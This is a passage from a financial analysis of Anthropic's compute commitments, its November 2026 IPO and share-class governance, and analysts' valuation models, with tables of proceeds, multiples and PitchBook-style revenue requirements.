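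If sales stopped growing, the $146.6 billion reserve would last until about the autumn of 2029. Revenue would stay at $81 billion a year, and costs other than compute would be about $27 billion, based on the third quarter's 34 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic would lose about $17 billion in the first year. From October 2027 the compute payments average $117 billion a year, so the annual loss would rise to about $64 billion.

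Anthropic would act long before then. It could leave SpaceX in the spring of 2027, cancel Microsoft capacity that had not yet arrived, let conditional contracts lapse and spend less on training. It could also ask Google and Amazon for easier terms, which they might grant because both own large stakes in the company. The estimate also treats all stock-based pay as a cash expense, which somewhat overstates the losses. Still, the reserve would get Anthropic through a bad year in 2027, but not through three years of flat sales after it.

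Anthropic can't fully rely on financing from its suppliers. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more and Amazon up to $15 billion, but Google can defer part of its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, Zinner reported. That part might therefore be unavailable just when Anthropic needed it. Amazon's money comes in $5 billion steps as the two companies reach milestones for computing capacity, so Anthropic can't simply draw on it to get through a slump.

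### Too much compute or too little

Tully worried that Anthropic's expenses "are locked in while the sales are far less certain". By his count, Anthropic could not cancel $441 billion (70%) of the $630 billion in contracts he examined.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026) relays a harsher calculation from the Financial Times. It treats the commitments as $1 trillion of invested capital that should earn 20% a year after tax, or $200 billion. At a 17% tax rate, that requires $241 billion of operating profit, and at a 40% operating margin, $602 billion of annual revenue. The test is too strict because Anthropic will pay most of this money over many years as rent and service fees, which are deducted before operating profit. The calculation requires a 40% margin after those costs and then a 20% return on the same payments.

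Others think Anthropic has bought too little compute. The research firm IDC (2026) judged in May that Anthropic had less committed capacity than OpenAI and needed more. Mowshowitz estimated in October that the commitments totaled roughly $800 billion and added, "They will need more."

His view depends on continued growth. If sales grew 8% a month for another year, Anthropic's run rate would reach about $204 billion in October 2027. If its compute use equaled 57% of revenue, it would then be using $116 billion of compute a year, just under the $117 billion a year that its commitments average from then to the end of 2030. Any growth after that would need new contracts or more short-term compute.

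The commitments have not grown faster than the business so far. At the end of 2025 they were at most about $105 billion, or nearly 12 times the run rate of $9 billion. The $900.9 billion is about 11 times the run rate at the end of October. But the same multiple is riskier now because growth has slowed to a fraction of its pace in the five months after December 2025, when the run rate grew fivefold. Calling the commitments reckless would be too strong, since growth of 3% a month could support them, but they leave little room for the low-growth outcome that Amodei said the company plans around.

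## From confidential filing to the largest IPO on record

Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion by selling shares in November 2026, which makes its compute commitments easier to fund. Most of the money came from its first sale of shares to the public, known as an initial public offering (IPO). Another $26.0 billion came from seven technology companies that bought shares privately. Added to the $146.6 billion of liquidity Anthropic had at the end of September, the proceeds bring the total to about $264 billion before fees. If sales stayed flat at October's pace, the September liquidity alone would run out around the autumn of 2029, while the combined total would last past the end of 2030.

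The offering closed less than six months after Anthropic's last private funding round.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 May | Private round of $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation |
| 1 June | Confidential draft of the S-1 |
| 15–17 August | Press reports of second-quarter revenue and the $65 billion run rate |
| 26 October | Public S-1 |
| 2 November | First amendment, with third-quarter accounts |
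| 10 November | Second amendment, with the $81 billion run rate |
| 17 November | Third amendment, offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 |
| 18 November | Pricing at $83, with 980 million shares |
| 19 November | First day of trading on Nasdaq |
| 20 November | Closing, with 1,127 million shares sold |

### The summer before the filing

The $965 billion valuation in May included the $65 billion of new money, so investors had valued the existing business at $900 billion. Anthropic filed confidentially four days later. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, cautioned that such a filing "is still a maybe", because a company can withdraw it at any time, sometimes without the public knowing. She still read the announcement as a sign that Anthropic wanted to go public before OpenAI, which now plans to list in 2027. She also guessed that both companies would watch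 how investors received SpaceX's offering, due later in June.

SpaceX raised $75 billion, setting the record that Anthropic would have to beat. Expectations for Anthropic's valuation rose well above May's $965 billion. The headlines of two Chinese articles about the confidential prospectus included a figure of $2 trillion.

### What Anthropic could say, and to whom

US securities law restricts publicity before a share sale, because investors could otherwise decide to buy based on claims they can't yet check against a prospectus. A company may not offer shares to the general public until it has publicly filed a registration statement, and the SEC can treat promotional remarks as an offer.

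SEC Rule 135 lets a company announce a planned offering in a short notice. The notice can include basic terms, such as the type and number of shares and the expected timing, but not sales figures. Anthropic published its June announcement under this rule. It said little more than that it had submitted a draft, that the offering would depend on market conditions, and that the announcement was not an offer to sell.

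Companies can say much more in private to large professional investors. Rule 163B lets a company "test the waters" before or after filing, mainly with institutions that invest at least $100 million in securities, such as pension funds and fund managers. The company can show them its revenue and ask how many shares they might want and at what price. It is still liable for misleading statements, and SEC staff can ask to see the material.

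The August figures appear to have gone out this way. The quarterly revenue was in documents for prospective investors, and the run rate was in updates that probably also went to existing shareholders. Ordinary savers learned of both only because someone told reporters. Anthropic had good reason to decline to comment, because publicly confirming strong sales could have looked like promoting the shares.

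The figures gave large investors an updated run rate while the S-1 was still confidential, ten weeks before it became public. A fund manager working out how much to pay in August could start from $65 billion, 38% more than the $47 billion Anthropic had last published in May. On 14 October, twelve days before the S-1 became public, Anthropic also told investors its preliminary third-quarter revenue.

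The SEC also requires a company that has used confidential review to publish its S-1 at least 15 days before the roadshow, where it markets the shares. The amendment of 10 November came 15 days after the public filing. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reported that the price range of $70 to $78 was set in that week's revision. The range implied a valuation of roughly $1.3 to $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion in the headlines.

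### From 825 million shares to 1,127 million

As of 17 November, Anthropic's planned offering was too small to break SpaceX's record. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares, which would have raised $57.8 billion to $64.4 billion within the price range. Even at the final price of $83, they would have raised only $68.5 billion.

Anthropic increased the offering by 155 million shares, to 980 million, when it set the price on 18 November. The company sold all the additional shares, while existing shareholders sold as many as previously planned.

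| Stage | Sold by Anthropic | Sold by existing shareholders | Total shares | Gross proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan of 17 November | 801.4 million | 23.6 million | 825 million | $57.8–64.4 billion |
| Pricing on 18 November | 956.4 million | 23.6 million | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Closing on 20 November | 1,103.4 million | 23.6 million | 1,127 million | $93.5 billion |

At pricing, the offering was $20.3 billion larger than it would have been at $74, the middle of the range. The extra shares added about $12.9 billion and the higher price about $7.4 billion. Companies can make such changes late because SEC Rule 462(b) lets them register more shares for the same offering in a short filing that takes effect immediately. Anthropic submitted this filing on 18 November.

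Strong demand made the increase possible. An unnamed early investor told the BBC that orders had reached ten times the number of shares available, Inquisitr reported. Actual demand was probably lower, because funds often order more shares than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order. The investor also benefits if the offering looks popular.

### The underwriters' option

The last 147 million shares came from an over-allotment option, also called a greenshoe. Underwriters, the banks that sell the shares to investors, usually sell about 15% more shares than the basic offering contains. They must then obtain the extra shares, which the option lets them buy from the company at the offering price, less their discount.

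If the share price rises, the banks use the option because buying on the market would cost them more, and the company receives the extra money. If the price falls below the offering price, the banks can buy the shares more cheaply on the market, which supports the price but raises no more money for the company.

Anthropic's underwriters had 30 days to use their option to buy 147 million more shares at $83 each, and they used all of it within two days. Buying those shares on the market at the first day's closing price of $97.17 would have cost them $2.1 billion more. Anthropic received another $12.2 billion before fees.

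EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) pointed out the drawback that the underwriters no longer needed to buy those shares on the market. Four days after the closing, the stock was trading below $83. If the underwriters had waited, they might have bought some of the 147 million shares on the market, and Anthropic would have raised less.

### The comparison with SpaceX

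Anthropic's offering was about 8% larger than SpaceX's before the underwriters exercised their options and 9% larger afterward. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) compared the initial amounts, and 金融界's *Anthropic行使超额配股权 集资金额将达935亿美元* (2026) compared the final ones.

| | SpaceX, June 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offering price | $135 | $83 |
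| Initial proceeds | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Proceeds with the option | $85.7 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Opening price against offering price | +11% | +34% |
| First close against offering price | +19% | +17% |

Early claims of a record compared the initial amounts raised. Anthropic's initial $81.3 billion was less than SpaceX's final total of $85.7 billion, so Anthropic held the record for both initial and final amounts only after its underwriters used their option to buy more shares.

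Some reports gave much larger totals. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, called $107.3 billion the biggest IPO on record, but that figure includes the $26 billion private sale. With the underwriters' option, the combined total is $119.5 billion, of which about $2.0 billion went to selling shareholders. The private sale was not part of the public offering, so neither total is comparable to SpaceX's $85.7 billion.

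The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. They bought 313 million non-voting shares at $83 each, the same price the public paid. All seven make chips or sell computing capacity, so they stand to gain from Anthropic's spending as well as from its share price. Amazon, a major investor and supplier, was not among them.

### The first two weeks of trading

The $83 price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company above the $2 trillion mentioned in the earlier headlines. They fell to near $97 in about half an hour, recovered to around $107 by midday and closed at $97.17, according to Constantin and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The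 Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day, so some of the decline may have had little to do with Anthropic.

Anthropic's stock opened 34% above its offer price, which can make an offering look underpriced. At the first day's close, the 1,127 million shares were worth $16 billion more than investors had paid for them. Ken Fisher, founder of Fisher Investments, had told Newsweek before the debut that investors often get a better chance to buy a company's stock long after it lists. A slightly better chance to buy Anthropic's stock came within a week. Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* that the stock fell as low as $75.61 on 24 November and closed at $81.91.

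The stock recovered just as quickly, from $73.85 during its first full week to a close of $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). This was its first close above $100. AiSeek described it as the first time the shares had passed $100, but they had opened well above that on their first day.

The shares rose 8.3% to a record close on 3 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). The German market article *Anthropic-Aktie* put the price that day at about $121, 46% above the offering price. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) valued the company at nearly $2.2 trillion during trading that day. AI stocks then fell and helped erase Wall Street's gain for the week, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

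The stock lost about a third of its value between its opening trade and its low, then gained more than 60% by 3 December. Anthropic published no new quarterly accounts in those two weeks, so the swings are very weak evidence about its sales. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Dario Amodei in October, warning that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. The swings support her warning about volatility, but large price swings in one stock are not evidence of danger to the whole system.

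Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, suggested that the company's governance and the supply of shares helped explain the early fall. He noted that other AI stocks were rising on the return of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Supply is a plausible concern. A price of $83 and a valuation of $1.5 trillion imply roughly 18 billion shares, so the public offering covered about 6% of the company. Earlier investors and employees hold most of the rest and can add to the supply as they become free to sell. Governance is a weaker explanation, because the same arrangements were in place when the stock reached its record ten days later.

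### Who controls the listed company

People who bought shares in the IPO can vote but do not control the company. Amendment No. 3 describes five classes of stock, two of which give their holders a share in the company's value.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
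| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Class F is a single share, held by a company whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei and their five co-founders. It gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, no matter how many other shares Anthropic issues.

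The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can generally elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up most of the board. The founders' votes decide the remaining seats, so outside shareholders could not elect any director without the founders' support. A buyer of the whole company would normally need approval from both the board and the stockholders, and therefore the support of both the Trust's directors and the founders.

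Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Because the founders hold more than half the general vote, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent.

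Anthropic defends the arrangement as a way to hold the company to its public purpose. Trustees who don't profit from the shares can more easily support directors who delay a lucrative but dangerous model. The arrangement is also a risk for investors, because the board could give up revenue and shareholders could not replace the directors. The prospectus has a separate section on the risks of the governance structure.

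Some critics instead worry that Anthropic's safeguards are too weak. On the day Anthropic priced its shares, a group of scientists signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", Constantin reported. The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web. This criticism is more about the company's conduct than its share classes, but the Trust is meant to influence that conduct through the directors it elects.

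## What revenue the share price requires

At the offering price of $83 a share, investors valued Anthropic at about 18.5 times its run rate, down from 20.5 times in May. The multiple fell because the run rate grew faster than the valuation, which rose by more than half. Whether either price was reasonable depends on how much Anthropic eventually earns, and analysts have tried to estimate the revenue it would need.

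### Multiples of run rate

A multiple of run rate is a company's valuation divided by its run rate.

| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Latest run rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| 18 November | about $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 18.5 |
| 3 December | nearly $2.2 trillion | $81 billion | 27 |

The December multiple is probably a little too high, because the run rate was a month old by then.

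The $1.5 trillion also includes shares that don't exist yet, such as shares employees can still receive. Ehsan valued only the existing shares, at $916 billion to $1.02 trillion within the original price range. At $83 a share, they are worth about $1.09 trillion, or 13 times the run rate. The larger count is better to use because the holders of those future shares will also have a claim on the profits.

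Anthropic was cheaper than OpenAI by this measure. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its September run rate. Anthropic's offering price valued it at about 43 times its revenue for the twelve months to September, while SpaceX, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, sold its shares at 94.5 times its 2025 revenue.

Comparisons like these show only which company is cheaper. In *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) recalled his earlier argument that investors would price Anthropic and OpenAI on measures such as run rates instead of valuing the businesses. Before the listing, some investors used a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028, although Outlook Business noted that looking two years ahead is unusual. The offering price puts Anthropic's value at less than eight times that forecast, but the lower multiple is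 useful only if the forecast is right. ION Analytics described a scenario in which customers move to cheaper models, a price war follows and Anthropic cannot reach the 2028 figure.

### PitchBook's reverse calculation

In June, PitchBook calculated what Anthropic would have to earn in 2030 to justify its $965 billion valuation. It assumed that shareholders want a return of 12% a year, which makes $157 due in four years worth $100 today. It also assumed that free cash flow would grow by 3% a year after 2030.

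PitchBook's published figures fit this formula:

Value today = F × (1 + g) ÷ (r − g) ÷ (1 + r)⁴

F is free cash flow in 2030, r is the 12% return and g is the 3% growth. The first part, 1.03 divided by 0.09, makes the company worth, at the end of 2030, 11.4 times that year's free cash flow. Dividing by 1.57 (1.12 to the fourth power) gives today's value, about 7.3 times 2030 free cash flow. The formula ignores cash the company generates or uses before the end of 2030.

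PitchBook put the required free cash flow at $120 billion to $135 billion, which the formula converts to a valuation of $873 billion to $982 billion. A valuation of $965 billion is near the top of that range and requires $133 billion of free cash flow. PitchBook was writing in June but counted the four years from the end of 2026. Adding the missing half-year would raise the requirement to about $140 billion.

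PitchBook converted cash flow to revenue by assuming that Anthropic would keep 30–35% of revenue as free cash flow. Dividing $120 billion by 0.35 gives $343 billion, and dividing $135 billion by 0.30 gives $450 billion, which roughly matches PitchBook's published range of $345 billion to $450 billion. The low end is too low because it combines the smaller cash flow with the higher margin. Using a cash flow of $133 billion for both ends gives $379 billion to $442 billion.

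PitchBook wrote that its range required growth of 62–73% a year from a $50 billion base, and that no software company had sustained such growth at that scale.

### The requirement at $1.5 trillion

The formula makes required free cash flow proportional to valuation, so a 55% higher valuation requires 55% more. The growth column shows the annual growth needed to get from the latest run rate to the required revenue in four years, the period PitchBook used.

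| Valuation | Free cash flow needed in 2030 | Revenue needed in 2030 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $965 billion (May) | $133 billion | $379–442 billion | 69–75% |
| $1.5 trillion (offering) | $206 billion | $589–687 billion | 64–71% |
| $2.2 trillion (3 December) | $302 billion | $864 billion to $1.01 trillion | 81–88% |

The offering price required slightly slower growth than the May price, even though the revenue target was much larger. By early December, the share price had risen enough to require faster growth than the May price had.

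Growth of 64–71% a year is also well above the roughly 43% that would let Anthropic cover its compute commitments at its recent cost ratio. Anthropic could therefore grow fast enough to pay its suppliers and still disappoint people who bought shares at $83.

Published forecasts fall short of this path. Goldman Sachs expects revenue to rise from roughly $52 billion in 2026 to $136 billion in 2027 (Chittum, 2026, *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’*). Revenue would then have to grow another 63–72% a year for three years to reach $589–687 billion by 2030. From the 2028 forecast of about $195 billion, it would have to grow 74–88% a year in 2029 and 2030. Growth that fast so late is unlikely, so investors who accept the 2028 forecast and paid $83 a share must be relying on different assumptions from PitchBook's.

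### Bear, base and bull scenarios

PitchBook also valued Anthropic under three scenarios and compared them with the path needed to justify $965 billion. As before, it calculates gross margin after all compute costs.

| Scenario | Gross margin | Free cash flow margin | Revenue in 2030 | Value in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | below 35% | 15–20% | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | 30–35% | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion |
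| Path needed for $965 billion | 40–50% | 30–35% | $345–450 billion | $965 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | 40–45% | $400–500 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

The offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, which is in the upper half of the bull-case range. December's valuation of $2.2 trillion is far above that range. By PitchBook's method, Anthropic's margin was 44% over the first nine months of 2026, which fits the base case, and 52% in its best quarter.

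Revenue is running ahead of PitchBook's forecast of $35 billion to $44 billion for 2026. Anthropic had booked $33.2 billion by September and would reach about $53 billion for the year even if sales stayed at October's level. PitchBook's 2030 revenue figures may therefore be too low, though a good start is weak evidence about growth four years later.

### PitchBook's triggers and the filings

In June, PitchBook was positive about the quality of the business and neutral on the price. It listed five findings that would make it more favourable and five that would make it less so.

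| Subject | More favourable | Less favourable | What Anthropic reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate at pricing | above $65 billion | below $55 billion | $81 billion | Favourable |
| Gross margin | above 45% | below 35% | 52% in Q2, 42% in Q3 (calculated) | Neither |
| Profit and cash | a profit under accounting rules in at least one quarter | positive free cash flow only after 2029 | operating profit of $974 million in Q2 | Favourable |
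| Revenue from related companies | below 15% | above 30% | no usable total | Unknown |
| Legal form and control | public benefit corporation | voting control concentrated with the founders | both | One of each |

Anthropic met the profit trigger on operating profit but not on net profit, because revaluing its convertible notes produced a huge net loss. PitchBook probably meant operating profit, since it discussed whether operating income would still be negative once stock-based pay was included. Free cash flow was also positive in the first half of 2026, at about $3.4 billion, partly because outside investors pay for most of the hardware.

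The published figures don't show whether related-company revenue meets the 30% trigger. Counting all marketplace sales would put it far above 30%, but the amount that Amazon and Google buy for themselves is unknown.

The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which clearly meets the unfavourable condition on control. PitchBook did not say how to weigh the conditions against each other, so no overall verdict follows from the list.

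PitchBook also set the run-rate thresholds when the company was valued at $965 billion. Scaled to a $1.5 trillion valuation, they become about $101 billion and $85 billion, both above Anthropic's $81 billion. An investor who adjusted the thresholds for the actual price would have treated the $81 billion as a reason not to buy.

In October, *Anthropic's Leaked Financials Reflect Fast Growth, but Not a $2 Trillion Valuation* (Rolfes, 2026) gave two further conditions that would strengthen the case for $2 trillion. Compute costs would have to fall as a share of revenue, and third-quarter revenue would have to be well above the $16.3 billion that flat sales at July's pace would produce. Compute's share instead rose 10 percentage points from the second quarter, and revenue was only 4% above $16.3 billion.

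### How much the assumptions matter

The table changes one of PitchBook's assumptions at a time, keeping the valuation at $1.5 trillion.

| Assumption | Free cash flow needed in 2030 | Revenue needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| PitchBook's assumptions | $206 billion | $589–687 billion |
| Shareholders want 10% a year | $149 billion | $426–498 billion |
| Shareholders want 14% a year | $271 billion | $773–902 billion |
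| Free cash flow grows 20% a year from 2031 to 2035, then 3% | $106 billion | $302–352 billion |
| Free cash flow margin of 40–45% | $206 billion | $458–516 billion |
| Free cash flow margin of 20% | $206 billion | about $1.03 trillion |

The assumption that fast growth ends in 2030 matters most. A company whose revenue had been growing by more than 60% a year would be very unlikely to slow to 3% the next year, and PitchBook called the assumption conservative. Five more years of 20% growth after 2030 would roughly halve the revenue needed in 2030, which Anthropic could then reach by growing about 39–44% a year from October's run rate. But this mostly postpones the required growth, because at constant margins revenue would have to reach about $750 billion to $880 billion by 2035.

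The required return depends partly on judgment. Investors who consider Anthropic risky should demand more than 12%, and raising or lowering the required return by two percentage points changes the revenue target by roughly 30%.

PitchBook's margins, on the other hand, look optimistic. They leave only 10 to 15 cents of each dollar of revenue for staff, marketing, partner fees and taxes. Partner fees alone were about 17 cents in the first half of 2026, and all costs other than compute and donation matching came to 34 cents in the third quarter. Those costs should fall as a share of revenue as Anthropic grows, but a 30–35% free cash flow margin probably also requires a gross margin above 50%. Rolfes himself later told Lauricella, in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, that justifying $2 trillion would require a gross margin of 70%.

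### Six quarters of history

On 29 October, three days after the S-1 became public, Cape Fear Advisors published a valuation that estimated the return a buyer would earn over ten years. It applied a growth rate to a figure for next year's revenue, multiplied the final revenue by a typical price-to-revenue ratio for a large technology company, and compared the result with the $2 trillion valuation reported at the time.

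The newsletter found that it could not reliably predict even next year's revenue from six quarters of growth data. Its estimate was about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continued, but $193 billion at the slowest of eight growth rates it measured from the filing. It then assumed that Anthropic would match the best ten years of growth that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had after reaching $60 billion in revenue.

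| Next year's revenue | Yearly return at $2 trillion | Yearly return at $1.5 trillion (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| $82 billion | 2.2–4.5% | about 5–8% |
| $193 billion | 11.4–13.9% | about 15–17% |

On the slow path, a buyer at a $2 trillion valuation would earn only 6.4–8.8% a year, even if Anthropic then matched the best decade any of the largest technology companies has had. A US Treasury bond paid about 5% with much less risk.

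The slow path now looks too pessimistic. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion in October, so revenue of $82 billion next year would mean almost no further growth. Goldman's $136 billion forecast for 2027 is about halfway between the two cases. At the offering price, that forecast suggests a return of about 11% a year if Anthropic also repeats Alphabet's best decade.

Cape Fear Advisors also calculated how much of Anthropic's price reflected growth that had not happened yet. It multiplied the company's annualized third-quarter revenue by 6.66 and 8.36, the multiples at which Meta and Alphabet were trading, and counted any part of the price above the result as payment for future growth. At a price of $1.5 trillion, that share was 62–69%, compared with 56–65% for Facebook when it listed in 2012, at most 19% for Google in 2004 and more than 90% for SpaceX.

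### Analysts since the listing

Most published recommendations have been to buy. The table multiplies each firm's target price, or fair value in Morningstar's case, by about 18 billion shares to get a valuation.

| Firm | Date in November | Price per share | Implied valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melius | 19 | $155 | $2.8 trillion |
| Needham | by 25 | $150 | $2.7 trillion |
| Canaccord Genuity | 24 | $135 | $2.4 trillion |
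| Wedbush | 23 | $120 | $2.2 trillion |
| New Street | 17 | $105 | $1.9 trillion |
| Morningstar | 19 | $92 | $1.7 trillion |

The shares traded at about $121 on 3 December, already above the lowest three of these figures. Baird began coverage that week with a buy rating and a target 13% above the market price, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026).

These firms must be using more generous assumptions than PitchBook did. New Street expects revenue of more than $500 billion in 2030, according to *New Street empfiehlt Anthropic-Aktie mit Kursziel 105 Dollar* (Seyfferth, 2026), but PitchBook's method would require about $750 billion to $870 billion to support New Street's target price. TMTPost's *Melius给予Anthropic“买入”评级，目标价155美元* reports that Melius expects long-term earnings of more than $5 a share and an operating margin above 30%. Earnings of $5 a share come to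 about $90 billion a year, less than half the free cash flow that PitchBook's method requires in 2030 to support even the offering price.

Morningstar, which owns PitchBook, explained its $1.7 trillion valuation in more detail. *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion* (Khan, 2026) assumes that revenue grows 47% a year for five years, which would take it from about $53 billion in 2026 to roughly $360 billion in 2031. PitchBook's method needs far more revenue than that in 2030 to reach the same valuation. Khan expected existing customers to spend much more, since Claude accounts for less than 0.1% of total spending even at the Fortune 500 companies that pay Anthropic more than $100,000. His bear case, with growth of 22% a year, valued the company at $500 billion, and his bull case, with growth above 60%, at slightly more than $3 trillion. When trading began, Khan kept his estimate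 of $92 a share and rated its uncertainty "Very High".

Scott Berg of Needham told Chittum that a price below $83 was "a steal", and compared Anthropic with Facebook. Facebook's shares fell 54% below their offering price in 2012, then recovered after the company learned to make money from mobile advertising. Its recovery shows that an early fall need not last, but Berg picked a company already known to have succeeded. Ken Mahoney of Mahoney Asset Management advised against buying because too much about Anthropic remained unknown. He cited the Financial Times estimate that Anthropic would need more than $600 billion in revenue. PitchBook's method gives a similar figure at the offering price, although the newspaper started from the compute commitments.
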